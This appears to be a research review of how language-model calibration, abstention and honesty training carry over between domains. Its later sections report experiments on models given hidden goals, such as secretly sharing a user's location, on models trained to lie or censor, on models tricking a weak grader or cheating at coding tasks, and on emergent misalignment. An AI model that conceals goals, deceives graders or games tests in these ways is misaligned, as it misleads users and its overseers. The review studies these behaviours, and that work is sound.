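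The calibration error is by far the largest on SimpleQA, where the share of right answers is furthest from the share in training. Even so, the models were much less confident on SimpleQA than on mathematics. Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the 7B model's average confidence was at most 35% on SimpleQA and at least 75% on mathematics. Its confidence was lower on the harder questions, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy.

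A method in which the model states its confidence only before answering did much worse. On mathematics, the 30B model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51, so it was giving nearly the same confidence to every question, and that confidence happened to match its accuracy. On SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.76, about what we would expect from a model that still gave 80% confidence while getting 5% right.

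GPQA is an exception to the rule that level fails first. The 7B model's level was tolerable there, but its ranking was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59. Part of the reason is that GPQA has four options per question, so a model can be right by luck. If the 7B model either knew an answer or guessed at random, over half of its right answers would have been lucky guesses, and even confidence scores that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would give an AUROC of only about 0.73.

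Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the estimate made before reasoning predicted a single answer and the later one predicted the average. For the 7B model, the swap barely changed the calibration error on mathematics (0.024 with the swap, 0.028 without), but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.30 to 0.53. A developer who compared the two versions only on new mathematics problems would have had no reason to prefer the one that holds up better elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the early estimate to pick up cues about subject, format and difficulty. If so, it is learning to estimate the base rate from the question, the information missing from the worked example.

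### When the level improves and the ranking doesn't

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that models start out using only a few high confidence values. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. This is hard to correct with reinforcement learning, because a model learns only from the values it outputs. They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model uses it. If a model gives "30%" once in a thousand answers, the push towards "30%" is at most a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards.

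Even within mathematics, a model's confidence can fail to track its accuracy. A model trained with RLCR was 39.1% less accurate on one benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the percentage of those answers that are correct and its own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 60% are correct, a correct answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value, and imitates the reasoning only in the correct answers.

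A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on mathematics and tested on eight datasets in other subjects, mostly general knowledge and reading. On those datasets, CalibSFT alone reduced the calibration error from 46.94 to 25.49 percentage points, but the AUROC (multiplied by 100) fell from 65.71 to 61.20.

This looks like the reverse of the worked example only if one ignores where the model began. It was right about 45% of the time, and its average confidence may have been as high as 92%. A general habit of sounding less sure would close much of that gap in any subject, without helping the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A drop in calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about its own knowledge.

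In the untrained subjects, CalibSFT followed by RLCR gave a lower calibration error than RLCR alone (18.20 compared with 31.17) and a higher AUROC (71.31 compared with 69.38). The model's average confidence also followed its accuracy more closely across the untrained datasets, with a correlation of 0.73 instead of 0.51. Eight datasets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it rose, as the theory of unused confidence values predicts.

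### Hard questions or wrong answers?

A good ranking can come from recognising hard questions, wrong answers, or both. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two in agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step the agent stated its confidence that it would complete the task. After training, it was better at ranking its steps by eventual success, but nearly all of the improvement came from knowing which tasks it would fail. When it made several attempts at the same task, training didn't detectably help it tell the successes from the failures.

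The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning the base rate, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was about 6%. In a second simulation, training did improve how well the agent compared attempts at the same task in the first few steps. Hathidara trained a new agent for that simulation, so the result doesn't test transfer.

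After seeing its own reasoning and answer, Finlay and colleagues' 7B model raised its confidence by about 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong, on average across the datasets it wasn't trained on. These adjustments are small, so most of the information behind its confidence must have come from the question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions reflected more than the general difficulty of the questions.

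A sense of which questions are hard may carry over to many subjects without being a general habit of examining one's own answers. It would also fail on a question that looks easy but has a widely believed wrong answer, the kind of question on which rules A (truth) and B (the checker's approval) lead to different answers.

### Borrowing a correction from another domain

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its confidence afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this for confidence expressed in words, such as "probably" or "I believe". They estimate a confidence p and correct it with the formula

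corrected log-odds = w · log-odds(p) + b

choosing w and b to fit a set of checked answers. Another language model then rewrites the reply with hedges that match the corrected number. The repair in the worked example is the case w = 1 and b = −ln 4.

They fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the average reduction in calibration error over five models. The starting confidence here is the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

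| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction borrowed from another dataset helped on average, including for the two other kinds of confidence that Yeh and colleagues tried. In two cases, a borrowed correction did better than the dataset's own. They explain that a dataset with only a slight bias offers little to learn a correction from, while one with a strong bias produces a firmer correction, which transfers if both datasets are biased in the same direction.

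Even when a model's confidence errs in the same direction in two subjects, a correction learned in one can make the other worse if it overshoots by more than the original error. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% in both subjects, but it is right 60% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. Lowering its confidence to 60%, as the first subject requires, reduces the error in the second from 20 points to 10. If the model were right 85% of the time in the second subject, the same correction would increase the error from 5 points to 25.

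*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* contains another successful case. A model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three separate evaluations. Training had evidently made the model overconfident by a similar amount on all three. The same approach would have worked poorly for the study's trivia-trained predictor, which was well calibrated on trivia but underconfident on most other tasks, because fitting a correction on trivia would not have revealed that underconfidence.

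### How much of each gain carried over

The three studies that trained on one subject and tested on others also report factual accuracy, so we can compare improvement in the trained subject with improvement elsewhere. Each cell below gives the change in the trained subject before the slash and the average change in the other datasets after it. The baseline is the untrained model, except in CALIBER, where it is a model that had learned only the output format.

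| Training | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, 7B | +0.15 / +0.14 | −0.50 / −0.19 | +22 / +3 |
| RLCR on mathematics, 7B | +0.11 / +0.07 | −0.29 / −0.20 | +17 / +3 |
| RLCR on mathematics, 8B | +0.10 / +0.04 | −0.20 / −0.16 | +6 / −1 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, 8B | +0.14 / +0.06 | −0.26 / −0.29 | +8 / 0 |
| CALIBER on mathematics, 7B | +0.16 / +0.04 | −0.18 / −0.31 | +2 / +1 |
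| CALIBER on mathematics, 30B | +0.19 / +0.15 | −0.12 / −0.30 | +7 / +3 |

Calibration error fell substantially in the untrained subjects in every row, sometimes by more than in the trained subject. The drop is less impressive for the models trained on mathematics, because their calibration error started higher in the untrained subjects and had more room to fall. After training, the error was still between 0.16 and 0.31 in the untrained subjects, compared with 0.02 to 0.14 in the trained subject.

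The gain in ranking carried over almost completely when models were trained on HotpotQA. When trained on mathematics, the smaller models kept between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain, and the 30B model kept about four-fifths. Size may explain the 30B result, as it did in 2022, but that model also had a different architecture. HotpotQA may be a better training ground because models learn from its missing paragraphs to notice when they lack information, a common cause of factual errors. Mistakes in mathematics more often come from a slip in the working.

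Accuracy carried over least, as we should expect when training can't supply missing facts. The small gains may come from better reasoning or from the model learning to state what it already knew. For example, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the 30B model's TriviaQA score from 53% to 57%, though mathematics problems could not have taught it trivia. Some of the gain on HotpotQA may come from the model learning how to phrase its answers, because Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected wording exactly.

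Training can also reduce accuracy in subjects it doesn't cover. When Damani and colleagues added a short supervised stage before RLCR on mathematics, accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48% to 44%, although that version had the best calibration there. They suspect that the supervised stage caused the model to lose some earlier knowledge.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model that can abstain has to decide whether it is confident enough to answer. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule, proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer scores −3.

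The model in the worked example answers when it is 80% sure. In the source domain, its answers earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points each. In the target domain, half of them are wrong, so the average is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point. The model's confidence ranks its answers as well as before, but it should have abstained every time. An error in the level of confidence that would be a minor problem if the model only reported a percentage therefore leads to many confident mistakes when the model uses that confidence to decide whether to answer.

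Further training can also destroy a model's existing willingness to abstain. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Afterwards it was much more likely to make up answers to questions that have none, such as questions with a false premise or about things that don't exist. HotpotQA doesn't teach models to make up answers, but if every training question comes with an answer, a model may learn to always give one. That habit evidently spread well beyond the training questions.

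Shi and colleagues then tested whether the model could no longer recognize questions it couldn't answer or had only stopped saying so. They trained linear probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining. The model also began admitting ignorance again after only 60 steps of training on examples of "I don't know". They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the expression of the model's self-knowledge but not the self-knowledge itself.

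The probes are the better evidence, because a model can learn in a few steps to refuse more often without learning when to refuse. But the probes separated questions that have an answer from questions that nobody could answer, and a model might tell these apart by how odd they are. A model that can detect that a question about an invented animal is strange may still be unable to detect that it has forgotten the year of a treaty.

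Their repair method, honesty-critical neurons restoration, uses 128 examples of admitting ignorance and 128 from the task the model was fine-tuned on:

1. Estimate how much each neuron matters for admitting ignorance and how much it matters for the task, from how strongly the error on each set responds to changes in the neuron's weights.
2. Select the neurons that matter a lot for admitting ignorance and relatively little for the task, in the layers where fine-tuning changed such neurons most.
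3. Return those neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their values before fine-tuning.
4. Adjust them slightly so that they work together with the neurons that keep their new values.

Shi and colleagues compared this with other remedies on five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report an F1 score, which rewards a model for refusing the unanswerable questions and penalises it for refusing others. They also report the refusal gap, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The averages over the five sets are:

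| Model | F1 | Refusal gap, in points | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% |
| Further training on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| Restored neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

F1 and the refusal gap differ in much the same way as level and ranking. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 66.7. Mixing "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning produced F1 scores close to that on three of the five sets, with refusal gaps of 7 points or less, so the model had learned to refuse almost regardless of the question. Further training on such examples raised the F1 by almost 19 points but the refusal gap by only about 2, so it too mostly made the model readier to refuse in general.

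Restoring the neurons widened the gap by more than 11 points on average and reduced accuracy very little. On the questions with false premises, however, the gap shrank from 23 points to 18, although F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3. The results were similar after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, where the average gap grew from 35 points to 46.

Restoration brings back an ability the model once had, so its success across several kinds of question doesn't show that newly taught abstention would spread as widely. It does show that a model can lose an honest habit in subjects the developer never targeted, while keeping the knowledge behind it. Like fine-tuning on facts, training models to reason can weaken abstention. Damani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which it often did.

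### Which part to rely on

A developer who trains a model's confidence in one subject and uses it in another can rely most on how it ranks answers when the new questions are similar in kind to the old ones and differ mainly in difficulty. The transfer from HotpotQA fits this description. So does the transfer from mathematics to TriviaQA, at least in the larger model. Checking even a hundred answers in the new subject then lets the developer correct most of the error in the overall level of confidence.

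If nobody can check any answers in the untrained subject, the model's overall level of confidence there can be trusted only if its bias is similar in both subjects. This condition holds when training reduces a general overconfidence, which accounts for much of the improvement in these studies. It fails when the share of correct answers drops sharply, as on SimpleQA. Requiring calibration in several training subjects at once would help only if the share of correct answers also varied among them.

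Abstention depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on whether its overall confidence is too high or too low, and on a habit of admitting uncertainty, which later training can remove. A general readiness to refuse carries over easily to other subjects, but it is harder to teach a model to refuse selectively. Accuracy carries over least. If a model hasn't learned the facts of a subject, training on other subjects can at most help it recognize when it is guessing.

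## Training honesty in one domain and testing it in others

Since 2025, several teams have trained honest behaviour directly in one kind of situation and tested it in a very different one. Their results are much stronger evidence for a single honest disposition than the lie-detector results were, although some of the gains may have causes other than honesty.

### From factual errors to hidden goals

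In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors, using a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects. The assistant answers correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. In both conversations, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model trains on both of the assistant's turns, so it learns to give false answers about half the time and to admit them when asked.

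They then tested the model on long tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The user gave it an ordinary job, while the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, contained a hidden goal and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model organised travel for a conference but had to book every flight with American Airlines, even though it was far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, they questioned the model about its goals.

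The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal, while the trained model almost always admitted it. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98. When there was no hidden goal, the model claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Li and colleagues also divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten rounds of questioning. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained one. Giving the model an innocent cover story did not change the share of details recovered in three of the four tasks.

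Another of their experiments suggests that the transfer depends more on honesty than on accuracy. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, mostly with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training the model to call its answer false, which was accurate but contradicted its belief, eliminated most of the transfer to hidden goals, but much of it remained when they trained the model to call the answer true. Training a model to deny answers it believes therefore seems to teach rule B (the checker's approval), not honesty.

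Part of the effect may come from the model becoming less obedient, because it had to break a confidentiality instruction to be honest. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. This drop looks too small to explain a change from never confessing to almost always confessing, and Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main cause. A test in which honesty breaks no instruction would avoid this problem. The hidden goal was also written in the prompt, so the model only had to report text it could see. It might find a goal acquired in training much harder to describe.

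Multiple-choice questions also worked better than open ones, and when the researchers dropped the opening multiple-choice question, the model denied or refused more often. This is some evidence for the habit account, since the fixed options resemble the yes-or-no admissions in training. Questions about harm worked worst, but a model that had booked overpriced flights could sincerely say it had done nothing harmful.

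### Why the model had to learn to lie first

GPT-4.1 hardly needed training to admit simple errors, because it was already 99% accurate when asked whether such answers were true. Li and colleagues tried training it only on the admissions, with the false answers included as context. On two of the four tasks, the model then admitted its hidden goal much less reliably than after the full training, and it revealed none of the details on any of the four.

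They suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less honest when asked about those answers, which gives the admission training something to correct. In support of this, training on the false answers without the admissions cut the model's accuracy about its own answers from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the admissions alone, with a system prompt that told the model to answer falsely, recovered part of the transfer.

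In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a less damaging source of errors, the model's own mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 answer exam questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. The two training sets had the same questions and format, but one used wrong answers the model had given and the other used wrong answers it had never chosen.

| | Trained on supplied wrong answers | Trained on its own mistakes | Untrained |
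|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| Confession gap under pressure to conceal, in points | 48 | 5 | about 5 |

For the second row, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer presented as its own, told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was truthful. The gap is the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. On two of the hidden-goal tasks, the model trained on supplied answers confessed almost every time, while the one trained on its own mistakes did much worse. Training on its own mistakes still had some effect, since both trained models continued to confess when the prompt only told them to defend the answer, and the untrained model did not.

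Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. One was that the model believes its own mistakes, so confessing them isn't honest. If so, training the model to confess answers it hardly believes should transfer better. They built two training sets of equally difficult questions. The model gave the wrong answers in one set 13% of the time on average, and those in the other 65% of the time. Models trained on the two sets did about equally well at admitting hidden goals, and both did far worse than the model trained on supplied answers.

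Both trained models rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. This counts against the other explanation, that the model had learned only to disown whatever it had said itself, because it should then reject its own wrong answers but not those from elsewhere. The model trained on GPT-4.1's own mistakes rejected such mistakes 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the other model, but it was less honest in the new settings.

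Neither test is decisive. The comparison of beliefs used few examples and one evaluation, and it could not distinguish an answer the model never gives from one that someone else supplied. All the results also come from one model, mostly with one training run per version.

A third explanation fits both papers, although neither tests it directly. A model that gives a wrong answer in good faith isn't lying, whether its confidence is 13% or 65%, so training on sincere mistakes doesn't correct any dishonesty. When the model is given a wrong answer that it would never have chosen, it recognizes the answer as false, and the training teaches it to state the falsehood and then admit it. If this is right, training a model on questions it already answers sincerely can't make it more honest, however carefully someone checks the answers, and the training has to include situations in which the model would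 otherwise have misled someone.

A system prompt that asks for falsehoods might create such situations without teaching the model to lie unprompted. Li and colleagues recovered part of the transfer this way, so it would be useful to measure how many factual errors that version makes.

### Admitting a false claim and avoiding one

If honesty is one disposition, honesty training should make a model both less likely to say false things and more likely to admit them. Self-report fine-tuning increased admissions but also made false statements more common. The model trained on supplied answers got wrong 48% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and Li and colleagues' own version got 43% of them wrong. The model also confessed to misconduct without doing less of it, completing its hidden goals and evading a monitoring model about as often as before.

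This makes the method suitable for auditing but not for a model that answers the public. Li and colleagues gave the trained model conversations from the untrained GPT-4.1 and questioned it as if the conversations were its own. It admitted the hidden goals slightly less often and revealed fewer details, and the cover stories now worked, but it still did far better than the untrained model.

The false answers spread less widely than the admissions. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks of science, mathematics and expert knowledge once they asked the model to reason step by step. The errors that Chaurasia and colleagues measured were on short factual questions, which are much more like the training data. The same training therefore seems to have made the model answer falsely in settings close to the original one, but confess even in long tasks that included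 no factual quiz, so each of the two accounts of honesty may be right about a different behaviour.

### Rewarding good conduct in health and testing it in code

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested training that covers much more than confession. They used a language model to write realistic conversations, each designed to test one of 15 traits in one of 12 domains. They defined truthfulness as staying with the strongest claim that the evidence supports. Other traits include openness to correction, fairness and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and these criteria determined the reward.

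The experiment compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The first received only OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement-learning data. The second received that mixture for 95% of its training and the trait conversations for the other 5%. On new trait conversations, the second model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the first.

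They then ran 53 evaluations that others had built independently, on deception, cheating at programming tasks, medical advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, including Ren and colleagues' test of honesty under pressure. The average change across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

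In one example of the intended change, a user asked for an encyclopedia paragraph presenting an airstrike on a hospital as confirmed, but admitted that the only sources were local videos and activists' statements. The baseline model wrote the paragraph and invented details of the crater and the metal fragments. The trait-trained model wrote that an explosion had damaged the hospital and attributed the claim of an airstrike to the activists.

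Two further runs tested transfer between domains. In one, the special 5% contained only health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception, judged from its written reasoning, rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

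The other run left out health and science and still improved results on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use criteria written by physicians. Transfer therefore worked in both directions, which would be surprising if training had taught only subject-specific habits.

The improvement depended on what the reward measured. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations from all the domains, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Training on difficult conversations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. However, the error bars reflect differences between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

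A model with a stable disposition should also keep it when a prompt pushes against it. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models' scores rose by about 0.09 when a prompt asked for careful medical advice, so the trait-trained model still responded to prompts. However, its training included health conversations, so this result shows that the trait persisted in a trained domain, not that it transferred to a new one.

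### Honest answers or refusals

A model can avoid lying by refusing to answer. Across the alignment evaluations, the model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the two models on cases that neither refused:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Score without refusals, baseline | Score without refusals, trait-trained |
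|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.377 | 0.544 |
| Deception, judged from written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Deception in tasks with images | 8.3% | 15.9% | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Covert rule-breaking ("anti-scheming") | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |

The paper concludes that refusals don't explain the improvement, because scores rose on 19 of 20 evaluations even with refusals excluded, with an average gain of 0.110. But seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits the model had been rewarded for, and the average gain is about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. On three of the four deception tests, the gain is close to zero.

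These figures may understate the change in honesty. Declining to write a misleading report can be the honest choice, and a comparison that drops refusals also drops the cases in which the baseline lied and the trained model declined. Still, a refusal tells the user less than an honest answer. For example, a model might respond to 100 pressured questions with 50 honest answers, 30 lies and 20 refusals before training, and with 52, 10 and 38 after. The share of responses that aren't lies rises from 70% to 90%, but the user gets only two more honest answers.

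The largest gain without refusals on an independent test was 0.218, for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks. The trained model refused these tasks slightly less often than the baseline, so caution can't explain the gain. But one of the 15 traits was pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which is close to not cheating. The gain may come more from that trait than from truthfulness.

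### What else the reward may have taught

Jagadeesh and colleagues always rewarded good behaviour as a package, so they can't say whether truthfulness alone would have spread. They favour the explanation that a model learns many possible characters from the text it is first trained on, and later training selects and strengthens one of them. Rewarding careful medical advice might then strengthen a conscientious character who is also truthful and doesn't cheat. Honesty would be only one part of this general disposition, so training that strengthened the other parts could make the model more honest without rewarding honesty.

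The trained model also scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering tasks, which should ease concerns that such training weakens other abilities. The gains also suggest that the reward improved something broader than honesty, perhaps how carefully the model works.

The models had already been trained before the experiment. OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, and the standard mixture in the other 95% presumably covers many subjects. Both models received that mixture, so it can't explain the difference between them. But earlier training may have linked good behaviour in health with good behaviour elsewhere, in which case the health conversations only had to strengthen that link. The result would still be useful to a developer with a similar model, but it would be weaker evidence that honesty learned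 for the first time in one domain spreads to others.

The graders' shared preferences are another possible cause. Jagadeesh and colleagues stress that the evaluations have different graders and formats, but if language models score both the training and many of the tests, they may all favor visibly cautious answers. In one printed example, a user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite diagnosis. The baseline answers that it is classic hay fever, while the trained model answers that the pattern most strongly fits hay fever but that it can't be certain online. A grader may prefer the second answer even if the trained model was no less confident than the baseline.

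The run with the helpfulness reward doesn't exclude this possibility, because that reward may not have favoured caution. Evidence from real use helps somewhat. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations draw on real conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The evaluations have different scales and leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the overall average gain of 9.1 points may overstate the improvement users would notice.

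### Models trained to lie or to censor

Honesty training is easier to measure in models that are dishonest to begin with. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025, compares ways of making such models honest. *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly review of research papers, reports that the suite contained 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. The best single method was to train the models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, using material unrelated to the tests. This raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

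This is real transfer, and the training fits the pattern in the self-report experiments, because a prompt that encourages deception puts the model in a situation where it might otherwise lie. But the training closed only about a third of the gap between 27% and full honesty. To tell how much of the honesty failed to transfer, we would also need to know how honest the models became on the kind of prompt they trained on.

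Models trained to lie may be poor subjects for testing whether honesty carries over between domains, because some may believe the falsehood or repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found, for most families, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model isn't hiding a belief, further training may remove its false statements without making it more honest.

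Censored models avoid part of this problem, because their developers trained them for ordinary use and they sometimes answer the forbidden questions correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses 90 questions about politically sensitive topics in China, with over 1,500 facts that complete answers should include. Training on general honesty examples about other topics had a large effect on one of two Qwen models. Over ten answers to each question, the original model gave 26% of the facts and the trained model gave 73%. The model must already have known these facts, because the training examples contained none of them.

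However, training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. The paper suggests that any further training may weaken the censorship, or that ordinary instruction data may itself encourage honesty. The honesty examples still worked better than Alpaca, so part of the gain may be specific to honesty. If the researchers had compared the results only with the untrained model, the whole gain would have seemed specific to honesty. When they kept the same ordinary questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, another censored model, honesty fell, so the effect of the ordinary data depended on who had written the answers.

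Reversing the labels is a stricter control. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes a test that trained models on examples ending in either true or false answers, for instance about whether a text's author is male or female. The paper reports that training changed the models' answers about censored topics, but by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. If honesty were a single disposition that this training could affect, true labels should have made the models more honest and false ones less so. Labels did matter in Li and colleagues' experiment, where confessions that matched the model's beliefs transferred much better than confessions that contradicted them, possibly because the model was trained to report on its own statements rather than just answer a question such as the gender of an author.

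### OpenAI's confessions

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to separate a model's confession from the behaviour it confesses to. After giving its ordinary answer, the model responds to a system message by writing a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it complied, and what it was unsure about. A second language model rewards the report for accuracy. The model should therefore gain nothing by lying in the report, even if its ordinary answer was an attempt to trick its grader.

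The researchers added this training to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning and tested it in new situations, where models sometimes cheat, make things up or deliberately underperform. The trained model reported the relevant misbehaviour somewhat more often, but GPT-5-Thinking, the model they started with, already confessed fairly well. When the researchers examined the confessions that had missed something, they found that the failures came from confusion or ambiguity, with no deliberate omissions before or after training.

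The training probably made the reports more thorough, which is valuable but isn't evidence that honesty transferred. There was little dishonesty to remove in either the training or the tests. On some tests the model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done, as we would expect if it had become more willing to list possible faults.

Another experiment did involve a temptation to deceive. The model had to write lines with a set number of words, and it learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines of the wrong length. Over the same period, the rate at which it confessed to wrong line lengths rose to nearly 100%. The experiment had no comparison model trained without confessions, so it is unclear how much of that rise the confession training caused.

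Anthropic's researchers also tried marking off a block for honest answers and, within it, trained the model only to tell the truth. This worked no better than making its ordinary answers more honest and adding the block afterwards. In the block, models told the same lies they had learned to tell elsewhere. So marking a block isn't enough to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and dishonesty learned in one output format can carry over to another.

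### Controls that would separate the explanations

The missing comparison is between a model rewarded only for truthfulness and a model rewarded for every other trait. Both should train on health conversations and then answer questions in another subject, such as law, under pressure to say something false. A third model would receive the same conversations with rewards unrelated to the quality of its responses. The table shows how the share of honest legal answers should change under four explanations:

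| What the health training changes | Reward for truthfulness only | Reward for all other traits | Unrelated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single honest disposition | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| A generally conscientious character | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| The strength of earlier training to deceive or censor | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Habits tied to health | Little change | Little change | Little change |

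Jagadeesh and colleagues' run with the helpfulness reward resembles the last column, and its result makes the third explanation unlikely for their model, though the Alpaca result makes that explanation plausible for the censored models. The second column would separate honesty from good character, but the traits need careful sorting first, because some of the other 14, such as making uncertainty visible, overlap considerably with honesty.

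The tests should count false statements, refusals and admissions separately, since self-report fine-tuning can increase admissions and false statements together. They should also compare each response with the model's answer under neutral questioning, as Ren and colleagues do, instead of asking a grader whether the response sounds honest.

Some of the legal questions should involve a common misconception that the grader used in training shares, so that rules A (truth) and B lead to different answers. Ideally, the starting model would have had no honesty training outside health. Few developers could supply such a model, so experimenters could instead repeat the experiment from several earlier stages of the same model's training and see whether transfer from health to law appears only after the model has had honesty training in both.

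## Training on false answers in one domain and testing honesty in others

If rewarding good medical answers makes a model more honest about law, training it on bad medical answers should make it less honest about law. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Most later studies measure it by how often a model gives harmful or illegal advice. But a model can sincerely recommend robbing a bank, so these scores don't measure honesty.

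### Lying under pressure after training on bad advice

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on thousands of examples of code, mathematics or medical advice. Each subject had a correct dataset, one with subtle errors and one with severe errors.

Hu and colleagues tested honesty with two benchmarks, MASK and DeceptionBench. MASK, by Ren and colleagues, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. Hu and colleagues used three of its scenario types: denying a fact given in the prompt, writing disinformation, and misreporting statistics. DeceptionBench has 180 scenarios in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A response counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief and the final answer contradicts that belief.

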